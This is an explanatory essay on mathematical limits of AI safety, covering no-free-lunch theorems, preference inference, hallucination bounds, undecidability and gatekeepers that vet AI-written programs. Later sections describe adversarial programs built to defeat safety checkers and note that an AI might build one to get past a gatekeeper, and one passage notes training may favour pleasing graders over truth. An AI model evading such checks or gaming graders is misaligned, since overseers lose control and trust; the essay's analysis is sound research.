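Deciding exactly whether a system meets a larger tolerance can also be hard, for different reasons. But a tester who accepts a small chance of error can draw inputs at random. If about 4.6 billion of them produce no failure, the tester can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, however many possible inputs there are. This takes many tests, but it is feasible. The estimate holds only if the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, so it can fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. Yao points out that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with one failure in a billion, would still fail every 11.6 days on average.

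Yao tries to extend the other barriers to small errors with a general theorem. It states that, under certain conditions, if perfectly safe systems make up a zero share of all possible systems, so do systems that are safe within any given tolerance. In the proof, Yao treats the systems that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. In fact, the systems that meet the strict tolerance are the subset, because any system that fails at most once in a billion uses also fails at most once in a million. The theorem cannot be right as stated, because every system meets a tolerance of 100 per cent.

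The claim that the share of safe systems is zero to begin with contains a similar mistake. Yao argues that a tiny change to the parameters of a safe neural network can always make it unsafe. But Yao also assumes that the margin of safety varies continuously with the parameters, which means that a network with some margin stays safe under all sufficiently small changes. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372 per cent) counted as safe, with an error rate below the chosen threshold of 1 per cent. That is a small share, but trying a few hundred systems at random would probably have turned up a safe one.

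## The view that learning from data cannot guarantee safe behaviour

Undecidability limits what anyone can find out about an existing program. Another possible limit comes from how modern AI is made. Developers don't write most of its behaviour themselves. They train a network on examples and rely on it to extend the pattern to other inputs. Some writers argue that nothing can justify this reliance, because any finite set of examples is consistent with every possible behaviour on all other inputs. If they are right, neither more data nor more tests can make a trained system safe.

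### The no-free-lunch theorems

The usual support for this argument is a theorem from *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either edible or not. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite. There are eight possible ways to label the mushrooms:

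| A edible? (seen) | B edible? (seen) | C edible? (unseen) | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no other learner can do better or worse. The rows come in pairs that agree on A and B and differ on C. A learner gets the same data in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one.

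The general theorem covers any finite set of inputs with yes-or-no labels. If one counts errors only on inputs outside the training data and averages over all labellings equally, every learner has an expected error of one half, however many labels it has seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which the spread of errors is also the same for every prediction rule. On each of three mornings, someone predicts from the previous days whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

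Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a counterpart for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let f be a function that gives the cost of each possible design, and let a₁ and a₂ be two methods of looking for a cheap one. Let d be the list of costs that a method finds in its first m trials, without trying any design twice. Then, summing over all possible functions f:

> Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

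Any given list of results is therefore equally likely under both methods, averaged over all functions. No method beats trying designs at random on average, and a method that does well on some functions must do correspondingly badly on the rest.

Wolpert applied the learning theorem to scientific practice. Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing them on data they have held back. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert's later account, compares a scientist who picks the method that did best on this test with one who picks the method that did worst. Without assumptions about the world, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first scientist's conclusions.

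### From the theorems to safety

This becomes an argument about AI if we replace "edible" with "safe to do". In training, the system is given the right label for only some of the situations it will meet in deployment. Even if inputs are only 30 bits long, a million training examples cover less than a thousandth of them, and any pattern of behaviour on the rest is consistent with those examples. Testing has the same weakness, as Gumbau Mezquita showed with the argument about finite tests. The theorems apply to all learners, so a better training method would not help.

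The trained systems people use plainly do better than coin tosses on new cases, contrary to what the argument implies in its strongest form. If the right answers were as random as coin tosses, a system would pass 30 fresh yes-or-no tests in a row about once in a billion attempts, and trained systems routinely pass far more than 30. Someone who thought all labellings equally likely would have to ignore this record and give even odds on the next test after a thousand passes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by Rao and colleagues (1995), who observed that the uniform average describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there.

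Wolpert knew that the true weighting of the labellings might not be uniform, but he put the burden of proof on whoever uses a learning method. As many possible weightings favour one method as favour its rival, so the user has to show that the true weighting favours their method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified the uniform weighting either, or even the idea that an objective chance process generates learning problems. Their reply seems right, because a theorem about an average has no bearing on a particular case without a reason for the weights.

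Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement, which needs no weighting, that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. A standard textbook version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, concerns learners that see at most half of the possible inputs. For each of them, there is a task on which its expected error is above a quarter but another learner makes no errors.

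This weaker statement is enough to show that data alone never guarantee safe behaviour. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favour some generalisations of its data over others, and the bias will be wrong for some tasks. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most standard methods explicitly take such assumptions as a second input, a set of candidate rules. Theorists can then prove that the method will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. In the terms of the general form, this shrinks S, the class of tasks, until a guarantee is possible. The guarantee is only as good as the assumptions, and it usually also requires that later inputs come from the same source as the training data, a condition that an attacker or a change in the world can break.

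The assumption that real problems have simple patterns seems to hold very widely, although nearly all possible labellings have none. Fewer than one in a thousand labellings have a description more than ten bits shorter than a list of every label, so patternless labellings dominate Wolpert's average. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are highly compressible and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even in fields they were not designed for. That would explain why one kind of network can learn so many different tasks.

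In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz tried to avoid making any assumption about the world. A forecaster who gives more weight to the methods that have done best so far will, in the long run, do about as well as the best method available, whatever happens. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because in a random world even the best method predicts poorly. The result gives little assurance of safety, since a good long-run average can include a disaster.

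A preference for simple rules also helps less with safety than with accuracy. Suppose developers train a system on answers that graders approved. "Give true answers" and "give answers that graders approve" are both simple rules, and they agree on every example where the graders were right. A preference for simplicity does not obviously favour the rule the developers intended.

### Inferring what people want

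Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a sharper version of this problem. One proposal for making AI safe is to have it learn what people want by watching what they do. If people were perfectly rational, their actions would reveal a lot about their goals. Because people make mistakes, the AI has to infer both their goals and how they go wrong.

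Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p represents all the person's rationality and irrationality. It turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

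Take Anna, who wants to give up smoking but smokes a cigarette every evening. The natural account is that she values her health and has a weak will. These four pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants every cigarette |
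| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |
| Reverses the reward, then plans as she really does | The reverse of her real reward | She wants to ruin her health and keeps sabotaging the attempt |

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it. A machine that acts on a wrong guess could do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever a machine does, its shortfall under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half the worst possible.

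Preferring simple explanations, the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any fitting pair yields the policy in one more step, applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The fourth is as simple as the natural account, apart from two minus signs. These proofs assume a programming language in which such steps are short, because a language could be designed to give the natural account a one-letter name.

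Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural account is more complex than the first three pairs. They argue that a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their minds about it. Their argument is plausible but falls well short of a proof. The fourth pair does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the most worrying, because we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

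To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, a system needs an assumption about people that does not come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This assumption gives definite answers, but it treats a regular mistake as a preference, so a system using it would conclude that Anna wants her cigarettes. Other researchers build in particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate pleasures, and infer their strength together with the person's goals. That works for Anna if she has one of the biases they included.

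Another option is to look at how a decision came about. In an example from the paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see which calculation it used, provided the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean.

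The theorem doesn't show how much a developer has to assume. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. A developer could rely on those assumptions by asking people what they want and trusting their answers over their conduct. Most people would accept that in Anna's case, but the choice to trust the answers can't be derived from the data, and it could be wrong for someone who is lying or confused.

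### False statements by language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide a test of such arguments. Researchers have claimed to prove that these models inevitably hallucinate, meaning that they make plausible but false statements, and have also measured how often this happens.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, which a computable function f supplies for every input. Its proof that hallucination is inevitable resembles Turing's argument about machines that print digits. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the proof, which lists all the models that some procedure can generate, and all the inputs. The proof then defines f so that f's value on the first input differs from the first model's output, its value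 on the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If f's value on the nth input differs from the outputs of all the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is correct, but f is a function built to contradict the models on the list, and it has no connection to questions that people ask. Because f is computable, some program outside the list gets every answer right. The definition of hallucination is also unusually strict, since a model that replied "I don't know" would count as hallucinating wherever f gives a different answer. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate, because the formal world is part of the real one, but the proof shows only that no model on the list can be right about every computable function.

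Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the problems of real models. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. This is consistent with the theorem because an infinite set of inputs can be extremely rare. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a billion characters, but nobody asks them.

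Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave a more informative proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It covers base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Turing's estimate is that the chance of the next fact being new roughly equals the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample. A model that imitates the text faithfully will produce new birthdays at about that rate, and it can only guess the dates. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

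Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They turn the model into a judge of statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Their basic bound, for text without prompts, is:

> err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err_judge is the share of statements the judge gets wrong in an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match actual frequencies. If the facts have no pattern, the judge does little better than guessing, so err_judge is near one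 half and nearly all the model's statements about them are false.

For birthdays, the correction terms are small when there is enough data. With a billion training examples, the terms other than δ lower the bound from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent. The δ term should also be small after ordinary training, because a model that was badly calibrated in this sense could improve its predictions by a simple rescaling.

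Calibrated base models therefore cannot avoid hallucinating, but a model that gives up calibration can. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it gives that reply far more often than the reply appears in the text it learned from. OpenAI concludes in its post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which appeared two months later, still holds that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed. That is true if a model has to answer every question, since there are some whose answers it could not know.

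Showing that a system which never hallucinates is possible is much easier than building a useful one. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing always pays. OpenAI gives results for two of its models on a test of factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
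| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The model that abstained made about a third as many errors and came second on accuracy. But it was hardly reliable, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. On 4,326 questions, this reduced GPT-5's share of right answers from 49 to 42 per cent and its share of wrong ones from about 44 to 14. The researchers also told the models how they would score errors. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer and gaining one for a right answer,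 so they would have done better by refusing every question. Allowing the models to abstain and telling them the penalty for errors were not enough to make them abstain at the right times.

Smaller studies also suggest that training and instructions can reduce wrong answers, though with drawbacks. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports cutting the rate of false answers to between 0 and 4 per cent on three older models in a test of 50 questions, but two of the models refused a tenth of the questions they could have answered.

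A system that answers questions can abstain when it is unsure, because silence is usually harmless. A self-driving car on a motorway has no equivalent of "I don't know", since stopping and carrying on are both risky. The case of hallucination is therefore more encouraging for systems that advise people than for systems that have to act.

### Whether universal approximators can be safe

By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, there is a neural network that matches it as closely as one likes. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) makes the still bolder claim that this power makes safety impossible, and compares the result to the law of physics that rules out perpetual motion machines. The argument is that any network complex enough to be useful must have catastrophic points almost everywhere, meaning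 points where a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the output, which may or may not harm anyone.

The central step treats a property of some networks as a property of all of them. The approximation theorem implies that some networks behave wildly, because some continuous functions do, but it does not imply that every network does. If all the weights of a huge network are zero, its output is always zero, whatever the input. For a more useful example, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, and proved that they can approximate every function with that property.

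Yao also cites a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function is dense with catastrophes. But Whitney's theorem on maps from the plane to the plane suggests the opposite. The only singularities of a typical map are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points, so most of the plane has neither.

The most common networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases. Yao counts these creases as catastrophes, but the output doesn't jump at a crease. The absolute value function, for example, has a crease at zero, yet moving the input by a thousandth moves the output by at most a thousandth.

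The numbers in the paper are a further warning. For inputs with two dimensions, Yao gives this bound on the share of catastrophic points, where C is the size of the network and δ is the size of the disturbance:

> share ≥ 1 − exp(−0.35 × C / δ)

Yao then asks how large a network can be if at most 1 per cent of points are catastrophic when δ is a thousandth. The answer is about 0.00003 neurons, so a network with a single neuron is some 35,000 times too big. Yao takes this as proof that no non-trivial network is safe, but it is better read as a sign that the formula is wrong. The bound gets closer to 1 as δ gets smaller, which would make networks more vulnerable to smaller disturbances. But a network that withstands every disturbance up to a hundredth also withstands every disturbance up to a thousandth. In another formula in the same paper, the dependence on δ runs in the correct direction.

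In response to the objection that networks work well in practice, Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space. That makes the claimed density much less relevant to ordinary use, so the argument depends on inputs that someone has chosen to cause trouble. Researchers have repeatedly found such inputs, called adversarial examples, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a network give a badly wrong answer. They are a serious and persistent weakness of the networks people have trained so far, but no theorem in the paper shows that every useful network must have them.

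## The view that engineers escape the theorems by choosing what to build

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern a checker that must handle any program. Engineers usually have to be sure of only one program, or a handful, and they choose how to write it. If a design is too tangled to check, they can replace it with a simpler one that does the same job. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof that schoolchildren can follow. On this view, undecidability is a reason to build systems that people can check, but it does not show that safe systems are impossible.

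### The reply from Cambridge

The comparison with Pythagoras comes from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Press reports had presented the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues as proof that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER replied that the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. People routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write code in ways that make those consequences easier to predict.

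CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". CSER is right that a programmer has to choose to do this, because the safety of ordinary code rarely depends on an open mathematical problem by accident. But it doesn't take much effort. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, so nobody could tell whether the program was safe.

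Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Such an AI could still outperform people at every task they routinely face, because those tasks are not arbitrary. This seems correct, since nothing in the theorem implies that a useful AI must be able to run every program. CSER also suggests that a machine able to run anything would still pick subroutines that were likely to finish and to help with its task. People do the same, although they could work through any program with pencil and paper. It is reasonable to expect a machine to choose this way, but there is no guarantee that it will, particularly if an attacker can supply the program.

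Designers have mostly made the opposite choice. Companies sell AI agents that write and run programs in general-purpose languages, because this makes the agents far more useful. Designers can keep that ability and instead limit what the programs can reach, as operating systems already do. seL4 is a small kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and shares it among other programs. Its developers have proved that no program running on seL4 can alter memory it has no permission to write. The proof holds for every program that could run on seL4, including programs that nobody could classify as halting or not, because it concerns how the kernel handles requests rather than what the programs compute.

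A system can run any program and still have a proved safety property. This weakens the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues more than CSER's own answer does, because it accepts their assumption. HaltHarm hurts people only if its last line affects the world, so if a kernel blocks that line, it doesn't matter whether the first part halts. The kernel protects people only from actions it can recognise and block. An AI could still harm people through a permitted channel, for example by giving persuasive but bad advice, without violating any property of this kind.

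CSER's reply is about what is computationally possible. CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict, and it accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

### Building from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues turn this view into a design method. They set aside the question of what people want by assuming that someone has already written a judge, a function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can tell for every model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They propose starting instead from a finite set of models and operations that people have proved acceptable, and building new models only by combining them. If every operation preserves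 acceptability, all the resulting models are acceptable, and there are infinitely many of them.

Operations that preserve acceptability are hard to find. Melo and colleagues show that combination preserves a different property, halting. One layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers does too. Acceptability can be lost in combination. A program that picks the best investment and a program that places orders may each be harmless alone, but together they could spend a company's savings overnight.

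For any model that halts, however, Melo and colleagues describe a simpler method. The system runs the model, then runs the judge on the output. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns another that the judge accepts. Nobody has to understand the model, because the filter makes every output acceptable by construction. The method needs an acceptable output for every input, which a system that has to act, such as a self-driving car, may not have. It also depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

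A filter is useless if the model never finishes. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text, and nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers already cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But if they run the model in a loop as an agent, they lose the guarantee that it will stop. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of rounds. They want only about 32 final states, so that a group of specialists can examine each one.

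Melo and colleagues go too far in saying that a system's other properties become decidable if it is guaranteed to halt. Møller and Schwartzbach's wrapper argument shows that no checker can always tell whether some input makes a program fail, even among programs that always stop. The claim becomes true if inputs also have a maximum length. A checker can then try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, although no computer could finish the search even for two-line messages. Melo and colleagues describe this problem as "decidable, though untractable".

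### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting machines to finite, halting ones only moves the difficulty. The objection rests on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. The proof brings the halting problem back in a finite setting:

1. Take any program and picture a record of its run as a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other.
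2. Write a logical sentence that describes a completed run. The first row is the starting state, each later row follows from the previous one by the program's rules, and in some row the program halts.
3. If the program halts, a finite grid fits the sentence. If it runs forever, none does, because the record never reaches a halt.
4. The sentence is therefore false in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts. A list of everything that holds in all finite structures would confirm, sooner or later, each case of a program that runs forever, and no algorithm can do that.

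Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI which modifies itself could end up in any finite configuration, so a safety guarantee would have to cover them all. But Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that certifying safety for "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable", by exhaustive search.

The concession also covers a system that can grow beyond a single machine, as long as its designers set a limit, such as the memory of all the computers on Earth. Such a system has finitely many configurations, and a checker could in principle go through every one. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only if there is no limit. Even then, it concerns a method that works for every possible statement, so CSER's point about arbitrary and particular cases applies again. For example, one short argument proves that a program with no means of opening a valve will not open it on a computer of any size.

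The remaining part of the objection concerns computing time. An exhaustive search that would take longer than the universe will last is of little practical help to engineers, so much depends on whether a checker can work faster.

### Which rules evidence can confirm

Tomás Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* works out what a checker can achieve under various conditions. In its scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and can study a program for any length of time, but must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else.

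An unsafe program is easy to confirm, because a record of the forbidden action settles the matter. As Pérez-Acle's halting argument shows, safe programs as a class are not confirmable. Other rules do worse:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every program that obeys? | Can it confirm every program that disobeys? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | No | Yes |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
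| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Publish a signed statement before acting | Yes | No |

To see why a leak can be impossible to confirm, consider a program whose secret is either 0 or 1. If the secret is 0, the program publishes a 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs another program, T, and publishes a 0 only if T stops. If T stops, the program publishes a 0 whichever secret it holds, so the secret is safe. If T never stops, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, so its output reveals the secret. Confirming the leak would therefore require confirming that T runs forever.

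Pérez-Acle's general theorem covers all rules about visible behaviour. A class of programs is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can generate a list of finite records such that a program belongs to the class if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. Once a program's behaviour matches a record, nothing it does later can remove it from the class. "Has signed a statement" fits this description. Rules that say "never" don't fit because the next step could break them, and rules that say "always eventually" don't fit because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

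An engineer can quickly tell which of a rule's verdicts evidence cannot always confirm by checking whether the rule permits or forbids a program that does nothing visible. If the rule permits it, evidence cannot confirm every permitted program as permitted, and the same holds for forbidden programs if the rule forbids it. This is because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

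Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can. This makes compliance easier to establish, but often by changing what counts as compliance. For example, a signed statement is evidence that the program signed it, but people usually care about what happens afterward.

### What a time limit changes

Deadlines make these questions decidable. To find out whether a program performs the forbidden action within T steps, a checker can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an enclosure that keeps its actions from having any outside effect. One might hope that a clever checker could read the code and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so for every program, by adapting Strachey's trick. Suppose a checker is fast and always right, and write a program d that does the following:

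```
run the checker on the text of d, with time limit T
if it returns "permitted", perform the forbidden action
otherwise, stop
```

If the checker returns its verdict with a few steps to spare, d does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that d runs out of time. On a computer that can simulate programs efficiently, the checker therefore needs at least some fixed fraction of T steps. The length of the code doesn't explain this slowness, because d is short: T takes only about log T digits to write.

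A checker that is always right about programs that use m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them, and roughly as much memory as those programs use. For large m, getting a verdict on every program is therefore possible in principle but impractical.

The theorem leaves two options that need less computation. A checker can be fast if it sometimes abstains. Alternatively, instead of predicting what the program will do, the gatekeeper can let it run and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it, which takes little more computation than running the program. The second option suits harms that a monitor can recognise in time, such as deleting a file. Pérez-Acle states that the forbidden operation in these proofs is a specified event, "not a model of harm".

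### What the gatekeeper must admit and what it may admit

All these results are about sorting every program correctly, and few gatekeepers need to do that. Let P be the set of programs that the rules permit, and let O be the programs that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit, perhaps because customers depend on them. The gatekeeper then needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

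> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Under Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. When O equals P, the only set that fits is O itself, so the earlier impossibility result applies. When O is small, the task can be trivial. For example, a gatekeeper that only has to admit programs that load a number and return it can recognise them by their text.

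The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and Pérez-Acle credits the case where O equals P to 2006 work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. It is useful because it replaces a question about all programs with one about the programs people cannot do without. To use it, an engineer has to specify those programs and then look for a checkable set that includes them.

How many safe machines a set leaves out depends on how crude the rule for admitting them is. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest rule on every possible machine of a certain very small type. This rule admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better rules exist for machines this small, because a checker can classify each of them exactly.

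No sound set can be complete, either. For every sound checker that gives evidence for its approvals, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker never approves. The program searches for evidence that the checker approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound checker can't approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. In a test with four simple checkers, the omitted program was about 940 characters longer than the checker. Engineers lose nothing by excluding this program, since it does no useful work.

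### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause trouble, by generating 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. The test was to watch each program for a fixed number of steps and permit it if nothing bad had happened:

| Steps watched | Unsafe programs that the test permitted |
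|---|---|
| 8 | None of those with 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% of those with 24 |
| 16 | Up to 2.9%, at the greatest length |
| 32 | Up to 0.2%, at the greatest length |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | None |

Most unsafe programs misbehaved almost at once, typically between the second and sixth steps. Methods that give only proven verdicts determined, without error, whether a program was safe for 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. They determined whether a program preserved confidentiality for 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status was known.

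However long the confidentiality test ran, it still wrongly forbade some programs that kept their secret, up to 0.37 per cent of them. Pérez-Acle traced every such error in the tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps to programs that published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. One report was therefore longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

The checkers did as badly as the theorem predicts against programs written to defeat them. Pérez-Acle wrote a version of d for each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Seven checkers were wrong every time, including one that simulated the program for half the time limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. The eighth, which simulated the program for the whole time limit, was always right.

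These results support the engineers' view as far as accidents go. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of software, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, but the results suggest that a program's safety is hard to judge only if the program is built in a special way. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper might build such a program. Even then, it matters how the checker fails. One of the seven losing checkers forbade everything, and it counted as wrong because d then did no harm. A hostile program can make a sound checker err only in this way, by forbidding something harmless.

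### The record of software verification

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, has a gatekeeper of this kind. Users can load small programs in a format called eBPF into the Linux kernel, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. A verifier first checks each program and admits only those it can prove safe. If it has gone through a million instructions without reaching a proof, it rejects the program. When the verifier rejects a safe program, programmers rewrite it until it passes. The main weakness has been mistakes in the verifier's code. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, a competitor used one to take full control of a Linux machine.

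In 2009, the developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the work took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists another early success, CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005. Such projects remained exceptional. Leo Yao wrote in the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that verified code was still too expensive for regular use in production.

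AI has since reduced that cost a great deal. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 widely used software libraries. The work took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as properties of the compiled programs. Claude then proved that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A small program at the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

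The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

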